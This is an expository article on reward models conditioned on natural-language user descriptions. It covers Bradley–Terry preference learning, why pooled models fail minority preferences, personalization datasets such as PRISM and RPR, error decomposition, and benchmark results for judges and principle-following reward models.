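# Reward models conditioned on natural-language descriptions of a user's preferences

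## Why one reward model does not fit everyone, and what a description adds

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns one number, a score meant to predict how much people will prefer that answer. Developers mainly use these scores to train an assistant to write higher-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to choose the best-scoring of several answers the assistant has written.

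Most reward models apply a single standard to everybody. A description-conditioned reward model also takes in a user description, which is a short text about the person, such as a profile, a summary of past conversations or a list of stated wishes. It can then score the same answer high for one person and low for another. In principle this works even for an unseen user, someone who contributed nothing to the training data. The description is useful only if it is true of the person, the model follows it, and the resulting scores predict the person's choices better than those of a strong model that doesn't use information about the user. A model can meet one of these conditions without the others, for example by perfectly following a false description.

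### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Comparisons are more stable over time than grades. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, using only pairs of models whose versions never changed. People's standards rose: between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad increased by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

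To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer). *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the gap matters, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. The usual test is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs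 in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, and guessing gets 50%.

### What happens when people disagree

Suppose a hundred people see the same prompt and the same two answers. Sixty prefer the short one and forty the long one. A pooled model, trained on everyone's choices together with no information about the individual, has a single gap d to set for this pair. Its average loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)),

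which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The short answer gets the higher score and the model predicts "short" for all hundred people. It is right about sixty of them. More data or a bigger network cannot lift it above 60% on this pair, because its input is the same for both camps. And a developer who uses the scores to select answers will send the short one to everybody.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove the general result that, for any pair in the training data, the fitted probability of each response equals the share of choices it received. They also prove that the model's error is larger for the minority. In the example, someone who always wants the long answer has a true probability of 0 of choosing the short one, but the model predicts 0.6, an error of 0.6. For the majority, the error is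 0.4. If the majority grows to eighty, the error rises to 0.8 for the minority and falls to 0.2 for the majority, so the model's average accuracy improves while its predictions for the remaining twenty people get worse.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, including who the person is. They prove that when there are many answers to rank, a pooled Bradley–Terry model averages preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others and ignores how strongly each person prefers one to another. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students,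 so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. In an invented case where 80% of users each lose 1 unit of usefulness from the information and 20% each gain 10, including it adds 1.2 units per user on average but still loses the vote 80 to 20.

It is harder to say how much of this happens in real data. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of only about 65% between human annotators asked which of two answers is better. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, but some comes from carelessness, vague instructions or indecision. The 60/40 split could equally come from a hundred people who are all torn and would each pick the short answer six times in ten. The pooled data would look identical, with the same gap of 0.41 and the same 60% ceiling. Knowing the person raises the ceiling to 100% if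 the split comes from consistent differences in taste, but no description of the person helps if everyone is torn in the same way. Telling the two cases apart takes several choices from the same person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people's preferences really differ. It collected 1,500 people's ratings of AI answers and compared groups who had asked almost the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the topic was held fixed. The paper also found no model that a majority would choose. In the American sample, the best of 21 models had a 45% chance of giving the top-rated answer among those on screen. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people usually had four answers to choose from and noise in the ratings alone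 would lower the best model's share.

People's preferences also overlap a good deal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set built around individual users' stated needs, reports accuracies of 70–75% for reward models that never saw the user's profile. Many of the personal criteria were also things nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure and actionable advice. To show that a description helps, a reward model that uses one therefore has to beat the pooled model, not just random guessing.

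### Adding the person to the formula

The repair is to give the score a third argument:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, z) = σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ).

Here z identifies or describes the user. If z records whether the person likes short answers, the model can set the gap at +3 for the sixty and −3 for the forty. It then gives each person's actual choice a probability of 95% and predicts all hundred correctly. This works only if z changes the gap. If z raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction cancels it and the model makes the same predictions as a pooled model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model built to use a learned user vector may ignore it when data are sparse and fall back to one reward for everyone.

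There are three kinds of z in use, and for practical purposes the big difference between them is what an unseen user must supply.

One is a user embedding, a learned vector of numbers that stands for the person. Li and colleagues store a vector for each user ID, made of a part common to all users and a personal offset. A new user has no offset, so the system uses only the common part until someone collects data and trains one. Poddar and colleagues instead use a small network, the encoder, to compute the vector from a few pairs the person has already judged, with no retraining. Two to eight pairs were enough in their language experiments. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions and estimate a new user's weights from 10 responses. The common complaint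 that embeddings cannot handle new people therefore applies to vectors looked up by ID, but not to those computed from choices.

Another option is to put the person's past choices directly into the model's input as in-context examples, instead of using a vector. A new user still has to supply some choices first. Each example also lengthens the input, which makes the model slower to run and, according to *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026), may make the reward harder to learn.

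The last form of z is text, the only form that lets a person with no history get personal scores immediately, by writing two sentences. A summarizer (a language model that writes the description) can instead produce the text from a person's history. It can use ordinary conversations, whereas the encoder of Poddar and colleagues needs judged pairs. The person can also read the text and correct it, which nobody can do with a vector of 512 numbers. A single fact in the text can help determine the better answer to many prompts. Pitis and colleagues note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer about etiquette on where the user lives. Text can also be combined with other forms of z. Li and colleagues' system accepts an optional text alongside the ID, so a newcomer who writes one does not have to rely on the generic vector alone.

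*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described a reward model for a language model, trained on people's picks among four candidate texts, with one reward for everyone. In November 2022, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, described what would now count as a description-conditioned reward model. Given a political question, one participant's written opinion and a proposed consensus statement, it predicted how far that participant would agree with the statement. The researchers recruited new participants for every session, so the model had to work for unseen users from the start. Its task was easier than that of later models, though, because the written opinion addressed the same question as the consensus statement. Embedding methods and the proofs about averaging followed in late 2023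 and 2024. Systems that write a description from a person's choices or conversations, such as SynthesizeMe and PLUS, came in 2025 and 2026.

### Where descriptions come from

A description can draw on four kinds of material: demographic facts, survey answers, wishes in the person's own words, and summaries that a language model writes from the person's history. Some of these indicate preferences more directly than others. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts demographic facts as implicit signals, alongside chat records and clicks, because a person's age or education doesn't state what they want, so the model has to guess.

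Survey answers are explicit and can be used in calculations. In Guan and colleagues' scheme, each person has a stance between −1 and 1 on each quality, such as length or formality. Each response is rated on the same qualities, and its personal score is the sum of stance times rating. They also caution that most studies assume preferences stay the same across contexts, although a person may want professional responses to technical questions and warm ones in casual talk. This caution applies to written descriptions too.

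Some survey questions do little to distinguish one person from another. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate on a hidden 0–100 scale how much various qualities matter in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread, so adding "values factual answers" to someone's profile gives almost no information about that person in particular. A question about whether a model's values should match the participant's own is more informative, because the average was 54 and the answers varied widely.

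### The datasets

PRISM contains the first three kinds of material for the same people, plus conversations that can be used to write the fourth. Participants first completed the survey, which covered demographics and the importance ratings and asked for two short texts, one on how an AI model should behave and one on the person's own values. They then held up to six conversations, some on any subject and others on something that mattered to them or that people around them would dispute. Up to four different models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

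Four rated answers in PRISM yield six pairs, so the ratings convert easily into training data for a Bradley–Terry model. But the participants were paid, English-speaking online workers, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Participants also chose their own topics, so a reward model has to apply what it learns from a conversation about abortion to one about recipes. The researchers told the language models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which means PRISM can reveal little about whether people prefer long or short answers, a standard example of disagreement.

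Chatbot Arena has far more votes but far less information about the voters. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total above 3 million. In the public voting log that Chen and colleagues used, the voter identifier comes from a network address, so two people sharing a connection may appear as one user. With no survey or profile, any description has to come from the votes and conversations, and few people leave enough of them. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, started from 13,383 Arena users and kept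 131. They required at least five pairs per person, prompts with room for personal taste, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. The same filters left 723 people from PRISM. Together, the two groups form PersonalRewardBench, which is unrelated to *Personalized RewardBench*. The disagreement filter makes its pairs harder than everyday ones, so accuracies on it run low.

The third common source involves no real users. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts with four AI answers each and had GPT-4 grade every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Poddar and colleagues used these grades to simulate users. UltraFeedback-P-2 has two types of user, one that always prefers the more helpful answer and one that always prefers the more honest answer. UltraFeedback-P-4 has four types, built from all four grades. They then removed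 the pairs on which all types agreed. Their pooled model scored about 50% on the two-type version, which was almost inevitable because the two types disagreed on every remaining pair. A large gain over the pooled model on these sets means that a method can work out which of a few fixed rules produced the labels. Real people have messier preferences and agree with each other much more often.

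## Two sources of error: a wrong description and a wrong reading of it

A description-conditioned reward model can mispredict a person's choice because the description is wrong about the person, or because the model misinterprets an accurate description. These errors need different fixes, since improving the description won't help if the model doesn't use it. Pitis and colleagues derive an inequality that separates the two errors.

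### Splitting the error

Take one prompt, two answers and one person. Let c be the true description of that person and ĉ the description the system actually has, perhaps one that a summarizer inferred. Write Δ for the true gap, meaning how much more the first answer is worth to this person than the second. Write m(c) and m(ĉ) for the gap between the model's two scores when it reads each description. The model's error is the distance between Δ and m(ĉ). Adding and subtracting m(c) gives

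Δ − m(ĉ) = [Δ − m(c)] + [m(c) − m(ĉ)],

and because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values,

|Δ − m(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the reading error, which remains even when the model has the true description. The second is the description error, the change in the model's gap when the inferred description replaces the true one.

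Suppose the true gap is 2.0, so that under the Bradley–Terry model the person picks the first answer 88% of the time. With the true description, the model's gap is 1.4, which predicts 80%. With the inferred description, the gap is −0.3, which predicts 43%, so the model scores the wrong answer higher. The total error is 2.3, of which 0.6 is reading error and 1.7 is description error. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, so the reading error alone would not have lowered it.

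The two sides are equal in this example because both errors reduce the gap. If the inferred description had produced a gap of 2.2, the total error would have been only 0.2, while the bound would have been 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The inequality gives an upper limit on the total error, not an estimate of it.

The description error depends on the model as well as the text. A false statement adds no error where it is irrelevant. For example, wrongly recording that someone is a vegetarian should not change the gap between two explanations of a tax form. A model that ignores descriptions has a description error of exactly zero, so if its gap is 0.4 whatever the text, the whole error of 1.6 is reading error. A small description error is therefore a good sign only if the model has been shown to respond to descriptions.

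Pitis and colleagues also cover the case where it is uncertain which description applies. Suppose a medical question comes from a doctor with probability 0.7 and a layperson with probability 0.3, but the system gives each a probability of 0.5. The model interprets both descriptions correctly, with gaps of +2 for the doctor and −1 for the layperson. The correct average gap is 1.1, and the system's is 0.5. To get the error of 0.6, multiply the error in each probability by the size of the corresponding gap and add the results (0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1). This analysis treats the average gap as the right target for an unidentified user. An ordinary pooled model doesn't average this way, so the result applies to systems that explicitly work out the possible descriptions.

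### Specific criteria and general profiles

The split between description error and reading error depends on how specific the description is. With no description, all the error is reading error, because there is no claim about the user to be wrong. A description that named the user's preferred answer would be trivial to read, but its writer would already have to know that answer.

Useful descriptions lie in between. A criterion written for one prompt, such as a request for a formal tone and technical detail about C++, is easy to apply, but the next prompt needs a new one. A general profile has to be written only once, but the model must then work out which of its sentences are relevant to the prompt, and what "values practical advice" implies for a choice between two poems. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth, with text becoming easier to apply but harder to infer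 as it gets more specific.

### Pairs of answers whose preference reverses

Measuring the reading error requires data in which the better answer depends on the text, and much of the data that comes with criteria doesn't meet this requirement. On Preference Bench, where every pair of answers comes with a criterion, the 7-billion-parameter judge Prometheus-2 agreed with the labels 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it.

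Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data, in which every pair of answers comes with two contexts that favour opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamin C and the history of the Hawaiian pizza, and is better when the criterion is nutritional and historical detail. The second covers sales and supply chains, and is better when the criterion is economic impact. The data also include each context as a scenario, in which a pupil is writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition. A model that ignores the context picks the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once, and scores 50%. With the context removed, the nine models in the study scored between 49% and 52%.

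GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly everything in the set. The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, they gave the model six of 40 categories, such as humour or legal compliance, and had it write two criteria and two good answers. They instructed it to write criteria on different subjects, not direct opposites like "short" and "long". They then prompted it to look for reasons to reject each result, which left about 32,000 pairs. Next, the model wrote scenarios that implied a criterion without stating it, and filtered again. The final set has 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

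In a small human check, the researchers themselves judged 100 examples of each type without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97 of the criteria labels and 95 of the scenario labels. They concede that their filtering made the right answer fairly easy to see once the context is known. RPR is a good test of whether a model uses the description at all, but a weaker test of whether it can handle a subtle or partly relevant one. Later work on personalization has reused RPR, including *MiCRo* (2025) and *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025).

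The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on about 34,000 examples. About 20,000 came from RPR and the rest from UltraFeedback, with generic contexts such as "Overall quality". Training took about eight hours on one GPU. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. Its last column comes from a separate experiment with five user profiles.

| Model | No text | Criterion | Scenario | Profile |
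|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM before fine-tuning (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning (7B) | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

Every model did best with criteria, worse with scenarios and worst with profiles, as the conjectured trade-off predicts. The drop from scenarios to profiles is less certain than the drop from criteria to scenarios, because the profile column has different labels.

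The small model's lead over GPT-4 Turbo should be discounted somewhat, because the same process produced its training data and the test. GPT-4 Turbo also had to rate each answer separately, in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and without reasoning first, and the researchers broke its ties at random. Multifaceted Bench, a set of answers written for different system prompts, gives a fairer comparison because the small model wasn't trained on it. The small model scored 78.7% on that benchmark, up from 67.9% before fine-tuning, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%.

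The reversals seem to matter more than the presence of criteria. After training on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's companion training set, the same base model reached only 90.8% on RPR criteria and 79.8% on scenarios, and its score on Multifaceted Bench fell to 64.1%, below its score before training. If the better answer is usually obvious without the criterion, training does little to teach a model to use it.

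Even after fine-tuning, the model's agreement with real votes depends heavily on the description. On 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the fine-tuned model agreed with the voter 77.2% of the time with no context. Adding a criterion that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two answers raised this to 78.1%. A criterion that GPT-4 wrote after seeing which answer the voter chose raised it to 90.9%. That last figure is not a realistic target, because such a criterion can reveal the choice itself. But the model was clearly able to use a good criterion, and one guessed without any knowledge of the voter hardly helped.

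### When the text asks for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also tried two instructions that no sensible user would give. For the nonsense criterion, they told the model that the exchange was a game and asked for ratings unrelated to the answer, so agreement with the original labels should drop to 50%. For the negative criterion, they asked for examples of poor answers and told the model to rate poor answers higher, so agreement should drop well below 50%.

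Many models largely ignored the text. Under the negative criterion, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with 69.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 72.7% when given no criterion, and with 86.5% of Preference Bench labels, compared with 88.3%. Under the nonsense criterion, Prometheus-2 agreed with 87.6% of Preference Bench labels. GPT-4 Turbo followed the criteria much better, agreeing with 49.8% of Chatbot Arena votes and 49.3% of Preference Bench labels under the nonsense criterion, and with 39.3% and 30.9% under the negative one.

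Fine-tuning on reversals only partly fixed the problem. Under the negative criterion, the fine-tuned model's agreement fell to 29.3% on Preference Bench, but only to 51.8% on Chatbot Arena. It had agreed with 77.2% of the Chatbot Arena votes without context, so a complete reversal would have given about 23%. This may be because both answers in every RPR pair are good, so nothing in the training rewards preferring a bad one. A model can learn to choose between two good answers based on a description and still fail to follow a description that conflicts with what it has learned about quality in general.

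### Five invented users

A profile has to work across many prompts. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 20 profiles, each from 20 RPR examples with the preferred answer picked at random. They dropped four profiles whose preferences changed too often when the order of the answers was swapped, and kept five of the rest that differed enough from one another. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the whole test set in the role of each of the five users, so no person supplied any of these preferences.

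Next, GPT-4 Turbo saw a few of each user's choices and tried to reconstruct the profile, and the fine-tuned 7B model used the reconstruction to predict the test labels. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| User | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 2: precise and factual | 78.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| Profile 3: creative and narrative | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
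| Profile 5: practical and inclusive | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |
| Average of all five | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |

Two choices gave about 40% of the improvement that the true profile gave, and 32 choices gave 85%. With the true profile, the model was wrong on 19.7% of pairs. With two choices it was wrong on 36.3%, 16.6 points more, and with 32 it was wrong on 23.8%, 4.1 points more. Wrong descriptions therefore caused a smaller share of the mistakes with 32 choices than with two, and most of the mistakes with 32 would have happened even with a perfect description.

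The average hides large differences between users. Profile 2 describes roughly what the model favours by default, so the description added little. Profile 3 describes the opposite, and without a profile the model did far worse than guessing. Profile 5 lists practicality, privacy, humour, clarity, narrative and respect for diversity, and the model reached only 67.2% accuracy even with the true text. A profile that gives moderate weight to many qualities may not determine many choices.

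These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The same system wrote the profiles, made the choices and reconstructed the profiles, using the same prompt to write the originals and the reconstructions. A paragraph of text contained everything that distinguished one user from another, which is not true of real people. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo recovered only 73.8% of its own labels from the true profiles. It had made those labels by comparing the two answers, with reasoning before each choice, but in the test it scored each answer alone, so some of the apparent reading error may come from the labelling method.

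### What a long profile costs

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six newer models much longer profiles. Each profile combined about 200 belief statements from World Values Survey respondents with four style preferences, such as warm or cold wording. GPT-4o wrote opposing answers to 24 prompts, and each of the six models had to pick the answer that fitted the profile. The best model scored 42% with no profile and about 75% with the full one. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the statements relevant to the question.

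The 99% is largely a product of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was perfect when it had the relevant statements. The drop of about 25 points is more informative, because the full profile contained the same facts and the models failed to find them or give them enough weight.

When one answer matched the person's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured the style match by about 33 points on average. The bias persisted when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements doesn't explain it. This is a problem for real profiles, because a line about tone can outweigh a line about religion even if the person never said that tone matters more.

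In a long text, the other parts can also affect how a model reads any one part. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an LLM judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria it assesses at the same time, even though the answer stays the same. Some preferences should apply only in certain situations. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation where a stored preference fits with one where the model should set it aside. Its main measure subtracts use in the second situation from use in the first, so a model that always applies the preference scores zero, as does one that never applies it. RPR has no cases where the model should set the context aside, because its context always matters.

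### Principle-following reward models

Another line of work avoids profiles and trains reward models to apply any principle written into the input. A typical principle is "Favour clear, concise language without jargon". Because the principle specifies what to reward, the model doesn't have to infer this from facts about a person. A user's stated wishes can serve directly as principles.

For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a principle, a prompt and several answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching a consensus ranking by four large language models. The test set, RABench, has 1,002 rankings built the same way and checked by two human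 annotators.

RewardAnything scored 81.9% on principles absent from its training, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. The test slightly favors GPT-4.1, which was one of the four models whose consensus supplied the labels. The more useful comparison is with a version of RewardAnything trained and run without principles, which scored 67.4%. Principles therefore added 14.5 points. The version without them probably still did this well because the candidate answers came from ten models of differing ability, all trying to follow the principle, and better models tend to write better answers by any standard.

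*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes its principles from human feedback. It extracts judgements such as "code readability: no" from comments written by more than 7,000 annotators and keeps those on which the annotators of an answer agreed, which leaves 1,414 distinct principles. Its reward model judges whether an answer satisfies a principle, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The model generates a single token and takes under a tenth of a second, whereas reasoning models like RewardAnything take more than ten seconds.

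PrincipleBench, built to test the new model, has 487 pairs of answers in which three people agreed that one answer satisfied the principle and the other did not. The new model scored 91.6% and RewardAnything 73.5%, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that received no principle scored 89.5%. The principles concern qualities nearly everybody wants, such as accuracy, relevance and the absence of repetition, so the test gives little evidence of how well a model follows a principle that people disagree about. RewardAnything's score was low partly because of a stricter rule, which required models that compare answers side by side to be right in both orders.

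Principles do have some effect on this model. Its score on JudgeBench, which mainly tests correctness, fell from 76.3% to 70.9% when the researchers replaced the principle suited to each kind of question with a fixed one, accuracy of information. However, neither test set guarantees, as RPR does, that a model ignoring the text will score only 50%. The results support the claim that models can learn to apply principles they have never seen, but they are weaker evidence that a model will follow one person's unusual preference when it conflicts with the model's default.

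### Reversing the text

A drop in accuracy when the text is removed is not enough to show that a model understands the text. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that read a person's past choices as in-context examples. On UltraFeedback-P-2, which has two simulated types of user, adding the examples raised one model's training accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1%. The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so that they described a person with the opposite taste. Across their tests, only 14% of previously correct predictions changed. The models were evidently using something in the examples other than which answer the person liked, and the researchers suggest shortcuts such as the questions the person had asked.

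That failure concerns past choices and is less likely with a sentence like "prefers short answers", but reversing written criteria can produce a similar result. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations while keeping the answers fixed. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

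These figures come from a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which was small and two years old by then. It was also bad at judging in general, since reversing the answer instead of the criterion flipped its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. The paper denies that limited model capacity explains its findings, but one weak judge can't establish that, so the reversal test is more valuable than the percentages.

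Evidence from more judges points to a milder version of the problem. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a marking scale but left the definition of each level unchanged. A judge that reads the definitions should reach the same verdicts once the numbers are converted back. The study compared the loss of agreement with each judge's ordinary random variation, and reversal did not improve agreement in any of the 35 combinations of judge and test. Numbers attached to a description can therefore affect a score independently of the words. A profile that rates "humour: 2 out of 5" could cause the same confusion.

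Consistency can't replace these tests, because a reward model that ignores its description would look perfectly stable when someone rewrote it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the material that judges assessed, sometimes in ways that should change the verdict and sometimes not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

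### Following a stated weight

Most of these tests check whether the text changes which answer wins. Descriptions often also include how much something matters, and a model can move in the right direction by the wrong amount, as with the gap of 1.4 that should have been 2.0. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that make medical decisions. The study didn't test reward models, but it is one of the few to check whether a model adopts numerical priorities that a user specifies.

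The models had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The prompt stated the penalties for missing an illness, raising a false alarm and deferring, which together determine when the model should diagnose. If the penalty for a missed illness is five times the penalty for a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, the model should diagnose whenever the probability of illness exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. A model that diagnoses only above 33% acts as if the penalty for a missed illness were twice the penalty for a false alarm.

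The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. They asked each model to estimate the probability of illness in every case, recorded its decisions, and calculated which costs best explained them. The implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to overshoot.

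Asking a model what weights it uses is a poor way to check them. When the models had been told no costs and were asked to describe their own, the costs they gave accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. Costs calculated from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%. Someone who writes "accuracy matters to me twice as much as brevity" would have to test the reward model on pairs where one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, because a model can have high pairwise accuracy on easier pairs with almost any weight.

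## Judges and reasoning reward models that read a profile

There are three common ways to turn a user description, a prompt and an answer into a score. Suppose a user whose profile reads "beginner cook, tiny kitchen, hates long answers" asks how to make risotto.

A scalar reward model takes the profile, the question and one answer as a single piece of text and outputs a number. It scores the other answer the same way, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. An LLM judge takes the profile, the question and both answers together and outputs whether A or B is better. A generative reward model first generates a list of what the user probably wants, then scores both answers against it. For a risotto recipe, the list might assign 40 points to brevity, 30 to using basic equipment and 30 to a sound method.

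| | Scalar model | LLM judge | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Profile, prompt, one answer | Profile, prompt, usually both answers | Profile or past choices, prompt, usually both answers |
| Training signal | People's choices, through the Bradley–Terry model | None | Worked examples from a larger model, then rewards for scoring the preferred answer higher |
| Output | One number | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | Criteria, reasoning and scores |
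| Cost | Needs training data, cheap to run | No training, but a large model must read a long prompt | Expensive to train, and writes a long analysis before scoring |

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses both a judge and a scalar model to predict which of two websites people prefer, describes the usual trade-off. A judge can use the strongest models without any training, but a scalar model with enough data from the same task can be more accurate and cheaper to run. A scalar model also gives the same input the same score every time, whereas a generative model may write different criteria on each run. This makes any single score less reliable, but averaging several runs can help.

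### Judges that know only who someone is

The easiest profile to write is a list of demographic facts, and the easiest way to use it is to give it to a prompted judge. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this approach by giving four language models the personas of real people, made up of demographics and whatever else each dataset recorded, and asking which of two responses each person had preferred or given. GPT-4 did best on average. It was right on 72.8% of pairs from PRISM, 63.5% from OpinionQA (a set of American opinion surveys), and 59.1% from a collection of reactions to upsetting news stories. It also scored 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but there one of the two responses openly displayed a trait listed in the persona, so the task was mostly text matching.

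The persona seems to have contributed almost nothing to the PRISM result. GPT-4 got 720 of 991 pairs right with the whole persona and 723 of 995 with only the persona's least informative item, both 72.7%. Presumably GPT-4 was mostly picking the response that nearly anyone would prefer. On OpinionQA, where neither response is better in general, reducing the persona to its least informative item lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 58.8%.

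Dong and colleagues call the underlying problem persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, tells you little about which drinks they like. To address this, they had the judge state its certainty from 1 to 100. With a threshold of 80, GPT-4's accuracy on the pairs that passed was 90.8% for PRISM and 80.4% for OpinionQA, but only 12% of PRISM pairs and 16% of OpinionQA pairs passed. People given the same profiles were about as accurate as the judge. On 300 OpinionQA pairs, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles limit accuracy more than the judge does.

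Later models still get little from demographics. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of profile for a 15% sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user and 63.3% with basic demographics, a gain small enough to be noise. It was 64.2% with the person's own statement of how an AI should behave, and 66.2% when that statement was combined with an inferred persona and the person's ratings of what matters to them.

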